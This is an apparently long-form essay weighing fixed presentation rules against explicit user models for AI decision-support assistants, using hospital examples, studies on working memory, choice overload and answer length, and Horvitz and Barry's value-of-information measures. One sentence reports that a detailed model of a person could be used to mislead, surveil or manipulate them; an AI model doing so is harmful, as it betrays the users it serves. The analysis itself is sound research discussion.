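# Does an AI assistant need an explicit model of its user, or are simple rules from cognitive science enough?

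## The question and the terms it needs

An AI assistant for decision-making gives a person predictions, findings or explanations and leaves the final decision to them. Such assistants help doctors with diagnosis, lenders with credit risk and drivers on the road, and each needs a way to choose what to show, how much and when. Suppose a hospital assistant has picked out ten findings in a patient's record, including an abnormal blood test, an old prescription and a shadow on a scan from three years ago. The doctor has one minute to read, so she cannot weigh all ten, and there are 120 ways to choose three of them.

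The designer can set a rule in advance that ranks the findings by how strongly each bears on the diagnosis and shows the top three to every reader. Alternatively, the assistant can hold some representation of this particular doctor. If she ordered the blood test herself and read the result this morning, she gains nothing from seeing it again, however important it is, and the old prescription could take its place on the screen. The rule needs few resources and makes no assumptions about her that could be wrong. The representation can spare her a redundant line, but the assistant has to get it from somewhere, and it may be mistaken. If she ordered the test but has not yet seen the result, an assistant that assumes she has will hide the finding she most needs.

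Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, want assistants that can infer a decision-maker's mental states, expertise, workload, goals and beliefs. They call building explicit mental models of decision-makers "a key path to building helpful AI assistants". But they grant that heuristics grounded in the principles of cognitive science may be enough in some cases. For example, an assistant could display only the most relevant insights for each task to avoid overwhelming the person with information.

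That is the only example they give, and they offer no test for when a heuristic is enough. Both halves of the claim are also quite modest. "A key path" allows for other paths, and "may be sufficient" is a conjecture for which they cite no experiment. The example is less simple than it looks, because somebody has to decide what "most relevant" means. In the hospital, the finding that matters most for the diagnosis may not be the one that would most help this doctor.

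### Whose model of whom

In psychology, a mental model is a simplified representation of some part of the world that lets a person take in new information and make predictions with little effort. Writers on AI assistance use the term for both the user's model of the assistant and the assistant's model of the user. A doctor's mental model of an assistant, for example, includes what it is good at, when it tends to err, and how far to rely on it. Steyvers and Kumar mostly write about this kind of model, but when they ask for assistants that build mental models of people, they mean the assistant's representation of its user.

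They raise the same question about people as about machines. They write that it is an open question whether people form an explicit representation of an AI or rely on basic heuristics, such as learning by trial and error when its advice helps. They also suggest that it might be useful for an assistant to infer how the person thinks the assistant works.

The older term "user model" avoids the confusion. It means whatever an assistant represents about a person to predict what they know, want or will do.

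### What counts as a user model

Researchers on natural-language interfaces argued over the definition of a user model in the 1980s, and their examples are still useful. In *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems* (1988), Kass and Finin began with a broad definition: knowledge about the user, encoded explicitly or implicitly, that a system uses to improve the interaction. They found this too weak because it gives every interactive program a user model. Even a FORTRAN compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, would have one, made up of its designers' assumptions about programmers.

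A system also needs more than data about a person to have a user model. Wahlster, in *Distinguishing User Models from Discourse Models*, also from 1988, imagines a personnel database with an entry for a Mr Jones. Jones himself asks the system what his bonus is, and it answers "40". The system has used information about its user, but nobody would want to call this a user model. It still wouldn't be one if the system had a rule that worked out Jones's status from his age and bonus. For Wahlster, a user model has to contain explicit assumptions about the user that may matter for how the system conducts the dialogue, and some component of the system has to build these up, revise them and keep them consistent.

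In his second example, a student tells a tutoring program that San Francisco is the capital of California. The program should now assume that the student believes this. It should delete that assumption once it has corrected the student, and add a new one once it has named Sacramento. But the wrong answer stays in the record of the conversation, because the student did say it. By this standard, a chat assistant that stores its past conversations has a record of the user, and whether it also has a user model depends on what it derives from that record.

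An explicit user model is a representation of the user that the assistant stores separately, where people or programs can inspect and update it. It could be a set of probabilities, a few numerical parameters or a list of written hypotheses ("has not seen the blood result"). Kass and Finin also wanted the model to have its own module, to use a language expressive enough to reason with, to describe classes of users as well as individuals, and to be general enough to serve several purposes.

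"Implicit" is more confusing because it has been used in three senses. Kass and Finin used it for the designers' assumptions scattered through a program. Elaine Rich, whose earlier usage they discuss, called a model implicit if the system acquired it during a session and explicit if the users had defined it themselves. With neural networks, an implicit user model has since come to mean information about the user that is present in a trained network's internal activity but not written down anywhere. For example, such a network might answer a message full of clinical abbreviations in the language a colleague would use, although no line in the system records that the writer is a doctor.

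Whether a model is explicit is separate from whether it is personal. Researchers fit a population model to many people and apply it unchanged to everyone, while a personal model has values estimated for one individual. A formula for how fast doctors read could be explicit and still treat all doctors alike. A stereotype falls between a population model and a personal one. It is a cluster of traits that a system attributes to a person based on one or two clues, then overrides as it learns more.

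For an assistant that displays information, what Steyvers and Kumar call a heuristic is a presentation rule. This is a fixed rule about what to show, how much to show or when to show it, based on findings about people in general. Two examples are "Show at most three findings" and "Show the AI's recommendation only after the doctor has recorded her own." Rules about quantity draw on two ideas from psychology, working memory and information overload. Working memory is the small store that holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. Information overload occurs when a person has more information than they can process, so that adding more makes their decision worse or slower. Steyvers and Kumar cite experiments in which excess information harmed decisions.

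A presentation rule and a user model are in the end two ways of estimating the same quantity, the value of showing an item:

value of showing = expected improvement in the person's decision − cost of attending to the item

A rule uses one estimate of each term for people in general, while a user model estimates both terms for the current user. For the doctor who has already read the blood result and remembers it, the expected improvement is roughly zero, so the value of showing it again is negative, even though ranking by medical importance would still put it first.

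### Three levels of representing a user

Liefooghe and van Maanen (2023) give good reason to treat the choice between a rule and a model as a matter of degree. *Three levels at which the user's cognition can be represented* sorts systems by how much cognitive theory they contain. It illustrates the levels with the limited capacity of human short-term memory (for this purpose much the same as working memory).

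At the loosest level, which they call anecdotal, the designers know that short-term memory is limited and build the system accordingly, but the system doesn't represent anyone's memory. At the computational level, the system represents a particular user's capacity limit, but not the mental processes that produce it. At the algorithmic level, it also represents those processes, such as rehearsal, the silent repetition by which people keep things in mind. In the example of the ten findings, an anecdotal design shows everyone three. A computational design estimates how many this doctor can handle. An algorithmic design would also simulate her memory as she reads, and could predict that she will have forgotten the first finding by the time she reaches the last.

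Presentation rules sit at the anecdotal level, though a system at this level can still respond to what its user does. Liefooghe and van Maanen illustrate this with flashcard software that teaches facts such as foreign vocabulary. An anecdotal program counts a learner's errors and adjusts repetition, spacing and testing, because all three help people in general remember. A computational program estimates the learner's ability and the difficulty of each fact, and predicts the chance of a correct answer from both. It revises both estimates after every answer and picks a next fact within the learner's reach.

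The algorithmic program they describe uses a theory of memory called ACT-R. Each fact has an activation, which is highest just after the learner studies or recalls the fact and then decays at a rate that depends on the learner and the fact. The program tests the learner on the fact whose chance of recall is about to fall below a threshold. It also predicts how long the learner will take to answer and uses the difference between the predicted and actual times to correct its parameters.

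Their argument for going deeper than the anecdotal level is that the same behaviour can have different causes. A learner who recalls few words may have a poor memory for them or may be tired. A program that reacts directly to the score cannot tell these apart, whereas a formal model specifies how a given mental state leads to a given behaviour and so gives some basis for reasoning backwards. This is persuasive, but it comes from a perspective article, with no trial comparing the three kinds of flashcard program. They also concede three limitations. A parameter called "ability" may not measure ability, so researchers have to validate it. The underlying theory may be wrong, in which case a system built tightly around it will inherit the mistake. And many tasks have no formal model, so developers have to stay at the anecdotal level until somebody produces one.

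They add that the boundaries between the levels "are not strict". Their own example, the ACT-R memory theory, supports this because it grew out of a type of analysis that researchers usually class as computational.

### For and against modelling the person

Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for structured models in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*. They want what they call thought partners, systems that should understand a user's goals, plans, limitations and possibly false beliefs, be understandable to the user, and share with the user an adequate picture of the world. Their central proposal is that engineers should build these properties in explicitly rather than leave them to emerge, perhaps in brittle form, from systems trained for other purposes. As a starting point, they would model people as choosing approximately the best action given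 their goals and their limited time, memory and attention. The assistant would then use Bayesian inference to weigh each hypothesis about a person by how well it explains what the person has said and done and how plausible it was beforehand.

Collins and colleagues point to working systems such as WatChat, which infers a programmer's misconception, and CLIPS, which infers a partner's goal. These systems show that the approach can be implemented, but not that a simple rule would have done worse. In medicine, Collins and colleagues say that no system yet meets their criteria. Their premise that language models do not robustly reason about other minds was a judgement on the models of 2024, so it may not hold for later ones. They also acknowledge that a good model of a person can equally be used to mislead, surveil or manipulate that person.

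Starting from how people teach one another, Gweon, Fan and Kim (2023) argue in *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn* that machines should not only predict human behaviour but also take account of human values, intentions and beliefs. In people this ability is called theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and using these to predict their behaviour. In an experiment they describe, which is similar to the hospital case, children had to show someone else a toy with 20 buttons, only 3 of which played music. If that person knew nothing about the toy, the children pressed all 20, because a newcomer who saw only the working buttons might conclude that every button worked. If the person already knew that only a few buttons played music, but not which ones, the children pressed just the 3.

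So the right amount to show depended on what the learner knew, and young children adjusted to it. A related finding poses a problem for any "top three" rule. When a knowledgeable teacher demonstrates one function of a toy and stops, children infer that the toy has no others, and they explore it less. A doctor who sees three findings from an assistant she trusts may likewise infer that the record holds nothing else important. An omission is harmless only if the reader knows that something has been left out, and whether they know this depends on the person. The experiments concern children and toys, and Gweon and colleagues warn against applying an account of human teaching to every interaction between people and machines. They also leave open the question of when the ability to adjust to a learner is critical, much as Steyvers and Kumar do.

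The opposing view is that an assistant needs only a good mapping from behaviour to response. A recommender system can learn which films people with a certain viewing history go on to watch without representing why they watch them. Liefooghe and van Maanen report this view and partly accept it. They say that such mappings may well be suitable for recommendation and that many useful user models are of this kind. This approach has a precedent in B. F. Skinner's teaching machines, which he designed from the study of behaviour alone. One argument for the view is that a mapping does not depend on theories of cognition, which go out of date and tend to hold only within a narrow domain.

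They reply that mappings fail where the system has to draw a conclusion about somebody's mind. Developers have trained software to detect deception from fleeting facial expressions, but psychological research has found that these predict deception very poorly, so an airport security system built on them is unsound however well its makers train it. The two examples are compatible, because a recommender only has to get the next film right, while the airport system has to be right about what a traveller is thinking. The hospital assistant could be either kind of system, depending on what its designers ask of it. A mapping may be enough to predict which finding the doctor will click on, but it is a much weaker guide to which finding she needs and has not thought of, since her past clicks only reflect what she did think of.

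The oldest of these sources, Kass and Finin (1988), is the most definite about when a user model is worth the work of acquiring it. They proposed to measure the model's benefit by comparing a system's performance with and without it, and to weigh that benefit against the work. They concluded that a user model is worth having only where the range of interaction is wide enough for it to make a difference and the penalty for errors in it is low. Where the penalty is high, they would leave responsibility with the user and give the model at most a secondary role. Programmers largely coded user models by hand then, and that work has changed a great deal since, but the penalty for a mistake has not. The hospital assistant meets their condition about range, because both doctors and patients differ, but it fails their condition about errors, because the penalty for a mistake is high.

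## Choosing what to show without knowing the person

With the penalty for errors this high, the hospital's designers might reasonably start with presentation rules alone. The assistant would rank the findings by their relevance to the diagnosis, show only the top few and put the rest behind a button. It would wait until the doctor had finished a step, to avoid interrupting her in the middle of an order, and it would explain a recommendation by what is unusual about the patient. Each of these rules has some basis in psychology, and each assumes something about everyone who will read the screen.

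### Ranking the findings and limiting their number

To rank the findings, the designers need a score tied to the task, such as how much each finding would shift the probability of the leading diagnosis. The psychological reason for ranking is that readers limit their effort. Steyvers and Kumar suggest that theories of rational resource allocation, which assume people direct their attention where it is useful, could predict when someone will disregard an AI's output because the benefit isn't worth the time. Such a reader stops partway down a long list, so the order determines what she misses.

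The order may also affect how she judges what she does read. Liu (2025), in *Bounded Minds, Generative Machines*, argues that a single confident response can anchor a user's judgement, and that a vivid patient story placed first can outweigh the evidence from clinical trials. This is a position paper without measurements, so it gives a reason to choose the order carefully but doesn't estimate how much the order matters. Any ranking by diagnostic importance assumes that all doctors have the same question and the same prior knowledge.

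The usual argument for showing only a few items comes from research on working memory. In 1956 George Miller estimated that short-term memory holds about seven chunks, plus or minus two. Nelson Cowan reanalysed the evidence in 2001 and lowered the figure to about four. Nielsen's *Cognitive Load Is a Budget, Not an Enemy* summarises both estimates for interface designers and advises them to design for four. Both estimates count chunks held in memory rather than items on a screen, so they don't by themselves justify a maximum of four findings per screen.

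Their limits apply to what people can hold in mind without looking. In a 1959 experiment that Nielsen cites, Lloyd and Margaret Peterson prevented people from rehearsing a string of three letters, and recall fell from about 80% after 3 seconds to 10% after 18. But a doctor who forgets a finding on a screen can look at it again.

A chunk is whatever a person's long-term memory lets them treat as a single unit, so the same screen can hold more chunks for one reader than for another. In a 1973 chess study that Nielsen describes, a master who saw a real position for five seconds could reconstruct it far better than a novice, but much of this advantage vanished when the pieces were placed at random. The master was remembering a few familiar patterns, while the novice was remembering separate pieces. Low sodium, high potassium and low blood pressure are three chunks for a first-year student, but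 a hormone specialist may see them as one, the typical picture of failing adrenal glands.

The limit starts to matter when people can't see the information. In *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people predicted how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms, using an explanation in the form of numerical weights, a decision tree or both. People found the decision tree harder to use from memory than when they could see it, and this made their predictions less accurate. This did not happen with the weights. The same problem arises in a chat whenever an earlier answer scrolls out of view. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), people rated a complex dialogue that included something to remember as 0.85 standard deviations more mentally demanding than a simple one, a large effect.

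Hiding information can even add to the user's load. Nielsen notes that five vague labels can be harder to use than twenty clear ones, because the user has to remember or search for whatever the designer removed. Research on memory therefore supports keeping in view the findings a doctor needs to combine, but it does not establish how many to show.

### When more information makes a decision worse

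Experiments on decisions are more directly relevant, including the two that Steyvers and Kumar cite on excess information. In the first, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight features of each apartment. Some people could see how the model worked and others couldn't, but its predictions were the same throughout. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at anticipating its predictions. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. This is good evidence that extra detail can distract from an error, but the detail here was the model's inner workings, so we can't use the result to set a maximum number of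 findings.

In the second, *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer and colleagues, 2019), more than 500 people played a decision game with an assistant. Explanations swayed only those who reported very little familiarity with the task. Among people who reported more familiarity, explanations led to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's advice even when it is wrong. The researchers varied whether people saw an explanation, not how much information it contained, so this is only indirect evidence about overload. It is better evidence that the same explanation can affect two readers differently.

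A larger body of work concerns choice overload, in which having more options makes people less likely to choose, or less satisfied with what they choose. In the best-known experiment, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) found that shoppers who saw 24 jams were much less likely to buy one than shoppers who saw six. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero. Results varied widely between experiments, and the paper could not identify conditions that reliably produced overload.

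Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice Overload*, disagreed. They analysed 99 results and found that overload does occur once you account for four factors: the complexity of the options, the difficulty of the task, how unsure people are of their preferences, and their goal, such as buying or just browsing. The two findings can both be true, because an effect that appears under some conditions and reverses under others can average out to zero.

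The number of options alone is therefore a poor guide for a designer. Two of the four factors, uncertainty about preferences and the person's aim, also differ between people looking at the same screen. Applying results about jams to a medical record requires further extrapolation, because a doctor has to weigh the findings together rather than pick one.

### How long an answer should be

Language models' answers could be much shorter. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared AI agents' answers to legal questions with reference answers by experts. The experts' answers averaged 536 words, while those of the wordiest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged about 2,320. Only one model wrote less than the experts. The extra text was mostly headings, background and step-by-step treatment of points that nobody disputed. Models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate, but GPT-5.5 had the second-highest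 score with about 990 words.

But cutting can remove substance. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) examined three research agents whose average report length ranged from about 1,800 to 7,600 words. The longer reports often scored better because they met more of the graders' criteria. But graders check whether a point is present, and a busy reader may never reach it.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 people, mostly professionals, judged whether each of 15 ChatGPT answers to critical-thinking questions was correct. The researchers had made seven of the answers wrong by changing the conclusion but leaving the reasoning intact. By the study's estimates, people recognised a wrong answer 25% of the time when it was short, 54% when it was of medium length and 31% when it was long. They recognised a correct answer between 71% and 81% of the time at every length.

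The evidence for the study's suggested "sweet spot" at medium length is weak. The ranges of uncertainty around the three figures overlap. Friedman and colleagues also sorted existing answers into thirds by word count, rather than writing short, medium and long versions of the same answer. If the wrong answers were spread evenly, each group had only two or three, and the mistakes in the medium group may simply have been easier to spot. All the answers were between 42 and 150 words long, so even the longest was less than a third the length of the legal experts' average.

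Large collections of real conversations don't reveal an ideal length either. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, analysed more than 84,000 conversations about finance and health, nearly all with ChatGPT and the rest with Gemini. They counted an answer as difficult if the user repeated the request or said they had not understood. Longer answers were not consistently harder. Among short answers, those with a more varied vocabulary had fewer repeated requests, but this difference shrank as answers grew longer. In the finance conversations, complex research tasks had about twice the odds of a repeated request. These measures cannot detect users who misunderstand an answer and act on it without replying, which is the more worrying case in health and finance.

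*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in a tutor's response was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn, and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, even after controlling for length. But the study did not assign response lengths, so the results for length may partly reflect tutors writing more for students who were already confused.

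A better test would assign response lengths at random and then measure comprehension. *HARP* (2026) describes one, in which people read short, medium or long responses in either technical or everyday language and then answer questions about recall and comprehension. Data collection had not begun when the paper was written. For now, it is defensible to cut the preamble and the undisputed steps, but a fixed limit such as 100 words would be a guess.

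### A score for information load

A measure of how much an explanation demands of its reader could replace guessing at a limit. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, propose one called explanation information load. In their experiment, 108 people decided 20 times which of two meals was better for someone with type 2 diabetes. They decided first alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of support, with 18 people for each kind. Chen and colleagues score a text explanation as log₂ of its length and a chart as log₂ of its number of components, and they score the other kinds of support in a similar way. They conclude that a balanced load, together with interpretable reasoning, works best.

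| Support | Load score | Reported effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence levels for the AI and the user | 0.602 | Improvement |
| Chart of past performance | 0.602 | Borderline |
| User enters confidence levels | 1.204 | No clear effect |
| Text explanation | 1.520 | Contradictory |
| Visual explanation | 1.749 | Contradictory |
| Questions from the AI | 1.965 | No clear effect |

The conclusion doesn't follow from these results. Two kinds of support have the same load score but different effects, and the clearest improvement comes at the lowest score. The study is inconsistent about the middle of the range. Its results section reports a significant improvement from visual explanations, but a few paragraphs later lists them among the methods that had none, this time with the text explanation's score beside them. The abstract and the conclusion attribute the improvement to text. The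 text explanation probably helped, but whichever explanation did, accuracy does not rise or fall steadily with load.

The score itself has problems. The chart had four bars, and log₂ of 4 is 2, but the published score of 0.602 is the logarithm of 4 to base 10. This alone would not change the ranking, since a different base rescales every score equally. A more serious problem is that the formula counts a unit of text and a bar on a chart as equal amounts of information. It also gives the same score whether the reader is a dietitian or has never heard of carbohydrates. The study combined participants' ratings of consistency and mental effort into one measure, which did not differ significantly between the six groups.

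Even the best result, for confidence levels, should be read with some caution. A language model estimated the user's own confidence, and its instructions included the correct answer, so an unusually low estimate could have acted as a hint. The study also had no group that looked at the meals a third time without extra support, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the meals.

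### Detail on request, natural breaks and contrast

The third rule, which designers call progressive disclosure, is to show the essentials and let the reader open the rest. It rests on the finding that people recognise things more easily than they recall them, so putting details behind a clearly labelled button adds little effort. *Restructure This* (2026) tested VisDoc, a system that turns documents for newcomers into expandable sections with short videos. Its users reported less frustration and a lower mental load than people who had the ordinary documents and ChatGPT. But VisDoc changed several things at once, so the videos may have helped as much as the expandable sections.

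The rule assumes that people will ask for detail when they need it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) studied the effect of an assistant's clarifying questions. People who had answered such questions opened the sources behind 37% of responses, compared with 46% for people who had not, but the difference was not significant. Those who had answered questions did not check responses significantly more often when the responses broke their stated constraints. Steyvers and Kumar report something similar about AI advice that people have to request. People must judge their own ability against the AI's to decide whether to ask, and a direct comparison with other ways of timing advice found no gain in overall accuracy.

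The fourth rule is to interrupt people between tasks rather than during them. Nielsen describes research by Sophie Leroy showing that when people leave a task unfinished, part of their attention stays with it and they do worse on the next one. *On the Need for Attention-Aware Systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006) found that, compared with the same interruptions between tasks, mid-task interruptions made people take 3% to 27% longer over the main task and make twice as many errors. The assistant could therefore hold its messages until the doctor signs an order or closes a record. To do this, it only needs to know where tasks begin and end, whereas *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes help whose timing adapts to the individual.

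This rule assumes that everyone's work divides at the same points and that the message can wait. A warning that the patient is allergic to the drug the doctor is ordering cannot wait. A natural break may also come too late to influence the decision, or so early that the advice replaces the doctor's own thinking. Steyvers and Kumar describe several studies in which the AI gives advice only after the person has made a first judgement. Some of these studies found better decisions and others found no difference. Delaying the advice has also improved accuracy in some work, perhaps because it gives people more time to think.

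The last rule is to explain by contrast. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of research in philosophy and psychology, concludes that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. They also expect a few causes, often the abnormal ones, rather than a complete list. Suppose the assistant suggests a blood clot in the lung where most doctors would first think of pneumonia. It should mention the swelling in one of the patient's calves, which pneumonia would not explain, and leave out the breathlessness, which either condition could cause.

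Rawshan and colleagues found that participants were worse at working out which attribute would change the AI's decision than at predicting the decision itself. This is a reason for an assistant to state the contrast outright, since a general explanation leaves the reader to do the harder task. But no one format was best in every case. Weights helped most with the wines and decision trees with the mushrooms, because the relationships in the wine data were closer to linear. Stating the contrast also requires the assistant to guess which alternative the reader has in mind. If a doctor had been considering heart failure and the assistant explains why it ruled out something else, it hasn't answered her question.

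### How the rules fail

The most dangerous failure is leaving out the decisive finding. This can happen even with a good ranking, because a ranking scores each finding separately. For example, the record of a confused patient with a tremor might contain a slight decline in kidney function and an old prescription for lithium. Each finding alone might miss the top three, but together they suggest lithium poisoning, because the kidneys clear the drug from the body.

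The designer would see little sign of this in ordinary use. Doctors would decide quickly and rarely complain, because they wouldn't know what had been left out. The errors would show up later, in cases where the decisive finding fell just below the cut-off. To find them, the designer can take old cases with known outcomes, check where the decisive finding ranked, and have comparable doctors decide using either the short list or the full one. If the full list prevents errors mainly in cases where the decisive finding ranked low, the cut-off is causing them. A line such as "seven more findings" would at least keep doctors from assuming the list is complete, but many of them would not open it.

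A short answer can also hide uncertainty. "Probably pneumonia, but a clot is possible" is easily shortened to "pneumonia". In the second stage of Chen and colleagues' experiment, people saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation or a confidence level. When the suggestion was wrong, they abandoned their own correct answer in 94 of 203 cases. Friedman and colleagues' figures have weaknesses, but they suggest a similar problem. With short answers, people accepted about 75% of the wrong ones and about 72% of the right ones, so their agreement did not indicate whether the AI was correct.

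A designer can detect this failure by plotting how often people accept the AI's advice against its confidence. If acceptance stays level as confidence falls, readers are not getting the information about uncertainty. The remedy is to exempt statements of uncertainty from the length limit. Liu recommends giving ranges instead of single numbers. Steyvers and Kumar report that people are more inclined to follow an AI when it expresses high confidence, which suggests that they use this information when they have it.

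The third failure is the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps novices can hinder experts. Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and Sweller described it in 2003, and Nielsen attributes it to redundancy. An expert already has an organised way of handling the problem, so step-by-step help only gives her more to read and reconcile with what she knows. For example, a guide to reading a heart trace might help a trainee but slow down a cardiologist.

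Average results can hide this reversal. If novices improve and experts get worse, a trial of the new guidance may show no effect, and the designer may conclude that the guidance is harmless. The designer has to separate the results by experience and watch for experts who take longer, skip the guidance or switch it off. Chen and colleagues compared people who were more and less familiar with diabetes management and found no significant difference in accuracy. But their comparison was unlikely to reveal a reversal, because they had excluded anyone with medical expertise in diabetes and the groups were very small. With text explanations, for example, 8 less familiar people scored 69.4% on average and 10 more familiar people scored 72.5%.

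Letting people skip the guidance solves part of the problem, as long as they can tell whether they need it. The hospital could also prepare one screen for trainees and another for consultants, but the designers would then have a user model, a stereotype based only on job title.

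## Finding out whether relevance differs between users

Separate screens for trainees and consultants are worth making only if the two groups would benefit from seeing different findings. The hospital can check this before it builds a system that estimates what each doctor knows. The check is easy to overlook because "most relevant" sounds as if it depends only on the finding. Steyvers and Kumar, for example, write of the most relevant insights "for every task" but don't specify which users they are relevant to.

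### The value of showing an item to one user

For a particular item i and user u, the value of showing becomes:

V(i, u) = EU(u's decision after seeing i) − EU(u's decision without i) − c(i, u)

EU stands for expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The last term, c(i, u), is the effort this user needs to attend to the item.

Both expected utilities depend on the decision this user would actually make, which may not be the best one. A finding can therefore be important and new to a doctor but worth nothing to her if she would prescribe the same drug without it. It can also be worth less to a novice than to an expert if the novice would not know how to act on it.

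### Choosing what to display at Mission Control

In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (1995), Horvitz and Barry worked out how to calculate this kind of value for NASA flight engineers in Houston, who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines on screens crowded with pressures, temperatures and voltages. If something looked wrong while an engine was firing, an engineer had to decide quickly whether to continue the burn, stop it or redirect the fuel. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, but stopping too early could force it to ditch in the ocean.

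Their software used a Bayesian network, which represents how faults and sensor readings depend on one another, to estimate the probability of each fault from all the readings. They called this the gold-standard model. Suppose an engineer can already see a set of readings E, and the software is considering whether to reveal another reading, e. It finds the best action given E alone and the best action given E and e together. It then scores both actions using the probabilities from all the readings, including any that remain hidden. The difference is the expected value of revealed information, or EVRI:

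EVRI(e) = EU[A*(E + e)] − EU[A*(E)]

Here A*(E) is the best action for someone who knows only E. If e does not change the best action, its EVRI is zero, even if e looks alarming. EVRI can also be negative. For example, a reading of falling fuel pressure could prompt a needless shutdown if the engineer can't see a second reading showing that the sensor has failed.

Another version, the net value, accounts for reading time. An action's utility depends on when the engineer takes it, so an informative extra reading can still do harm by delaying the response.

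EVRI assumes that the engineer draws the right conclusion from whatever is on the screen. Horvitz and Barry's more general measure, the expected value of displayed information (EVDI), drops this assumption and uses the probability that this user would take each action:

EVDI(e) = Σ p(Aᵢ | E, e) · EU(Aᵢ, t(E + e)) − Σ p(Aᵢ | E) · EU(Aᵢ, t(E))

The sums run over the possible actions Aᵢ, and t is the delay while the user reads. The user model enters through the probabilities p.

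Some invented numbers for the hospital example show how relevance can differ between users. Suppose a patient's full record makes a blood clot so likely that the expected utility is 80 for treating a clot and 30 for treating pneumonia. An ideal reader would switch from treating pneumonia to treating a clot on learning that the patient's calf is swollen, so the EVRI of the swelling is 50. A trainee might treat for a clot 20% of the time without this finding and 60% of the time with it, a gain of 20. A lung specialist might go from 90% to 95%, a gain of 2.5. If the delay lowers utility by 3, the assistant should show the swelling to the trainee but not to the specialist.

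Horvitz and Barry estimated what trainees would believe by asking experienced trainers to take the gold-standard network and remove the distinctions that trainees had not yet learned. Predicting actions from those beliefs was harder, because people don't always choose the action their beliefs favour.

For live monitoring they preferred EVRI, which doesn't model individual users, because only experts made decisions during a flight, and the experts were alike and close to the ideal. They thought EVDI more promising for training, but noted that it took more engineering because somebody had to model the users. There is little evidence about how well either measure worked. An earlier version of their system went into service in 1993, but EVRI was still in a prototype, which used colour to highlight critical readings. They report that experts and trainers were enthusiastic, but give no measurements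 of the engineers' decisions.

Calculating the value of every combination of readings takes too long, so they suggest valuing readings one at a time or in clusters. Valuing them one at a time could fail in the earlier case of lithium poisoning, because the kidney result or the old prescription alone might not change the treatment, and each would then have an EVRI of zero.

### Two warnings and room for one

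A simpler example shows when it helps to know who is reading. Suppose the hospital's screen has room for one warning. Warning A prevents a loss of 10 and warning B a loss of 4, but only if the doctor did not already know about the problem. Reading either warning is itself a loss of 1. The doctors are generalists or specialists, and the two groups differ only in how often they already know about A.

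| Doctor | Chance of not knowing A | Value of showing A | Chance of not knowing B | Value of showing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 |
| Specialist | 0.05 | 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 |

An assistant that knew each doctor's type would show A to generalists and B to specialists. If 10% of the doctors are specialists, this is worth an average of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.70 per case. The rule of always showing A is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 3.55. A user model that identifies the doctor's type can therefore add at most 0.15 per case, before subtracting the cost of building it.

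The gain from knowing each doctor's type depends on the mix of doctors. If a share s of them are specialists, always showing A is worth 4 − 4.5s, always showing B is worth 1, and knowing the type is worth 4 − 3s. The gain over the better rule is therefore 1.5s until specialists make up two thirds of the doctors, and 3(1 − s) after that. It peaks at 1.0 when the share is two thirds, where the two rules do equally well. If nearly all the doctors are specialists, the hospital can show B to everyone and lose little.

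This gives a general test: a user model has value here only if it would change what the assistant shows. In symbols, the most that knowing the user can be worth is:

average over users of [max over i of V(i, u)] − max over i of [average over users of V(i, u)]

The first term picks the best item for each user, and the second picks the single item that does best on average. They are equal whenever one item is best for everyone, which can happen even when users differ a great deal. If specialists lacked A with probability 0.25, half as often as generalists, A would still be worth 1.5 to them and B only 1. A would then be the right choice for every doctor, so even a perfect model of their types would not improve the selection.

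The same test applies to any clue about a user. In this example, the assistant should switch from A to B only when it is more than two thirds sure that the doctor is a specialist. Suppose 10% of doctors are specialists, and 80% of specialists but only 10% of generalists use a certain technical term. A doctor who uses the term then has a 47% chance of being a specialist, up from 10%. That is a large increase, but the assistant should still show A. A clue would have to be more than 18 times as common among specialists as among generalists to change the choice.

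Treating a specialist correctly gains 1.5, but mistaking a generalist for a specialist loses 3, and there are nine times as many generalists. Even if the model recognised every specialist, and so gained the maximum of 0.15, it would do worse than the simple rule if it misclassified more than about 1 in 18 generalists.

But the limit of 0.15 applies only to a model of the doctor's type. If the gaps in a doctor's knowledge are independent, an assistant that knew exactly which of the two facts each doctor lacked, and could leave the space blank if she lacked neither, would achieve an average value of about 4.91 per case. That is 1.36 more than always showing A. Most of the relevant variation in this example is between doctors of the same type, so the hospital would gain little from asking about specialties and much more from finding out which results each doctor has already read.

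### Measuring how much people differ

In practice, the designer has no table of values, but web search researchers have developed a way to measure how much people's needs differ. In *Potential for Personalization*, Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2009) asked Microsoft employees to rate at least 40 results for a query as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant to them personally, and collected 699 such sets of ratings.

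The researchers scored each ordering of the results by giving more points to relevant results near the top, and scaled the scores so that each person's ideal ordering scored 1. They then found the single ordering with the highest average score for a group. The gap between that average and 1, which they call the potential for personalization, grows as the group gets larger.

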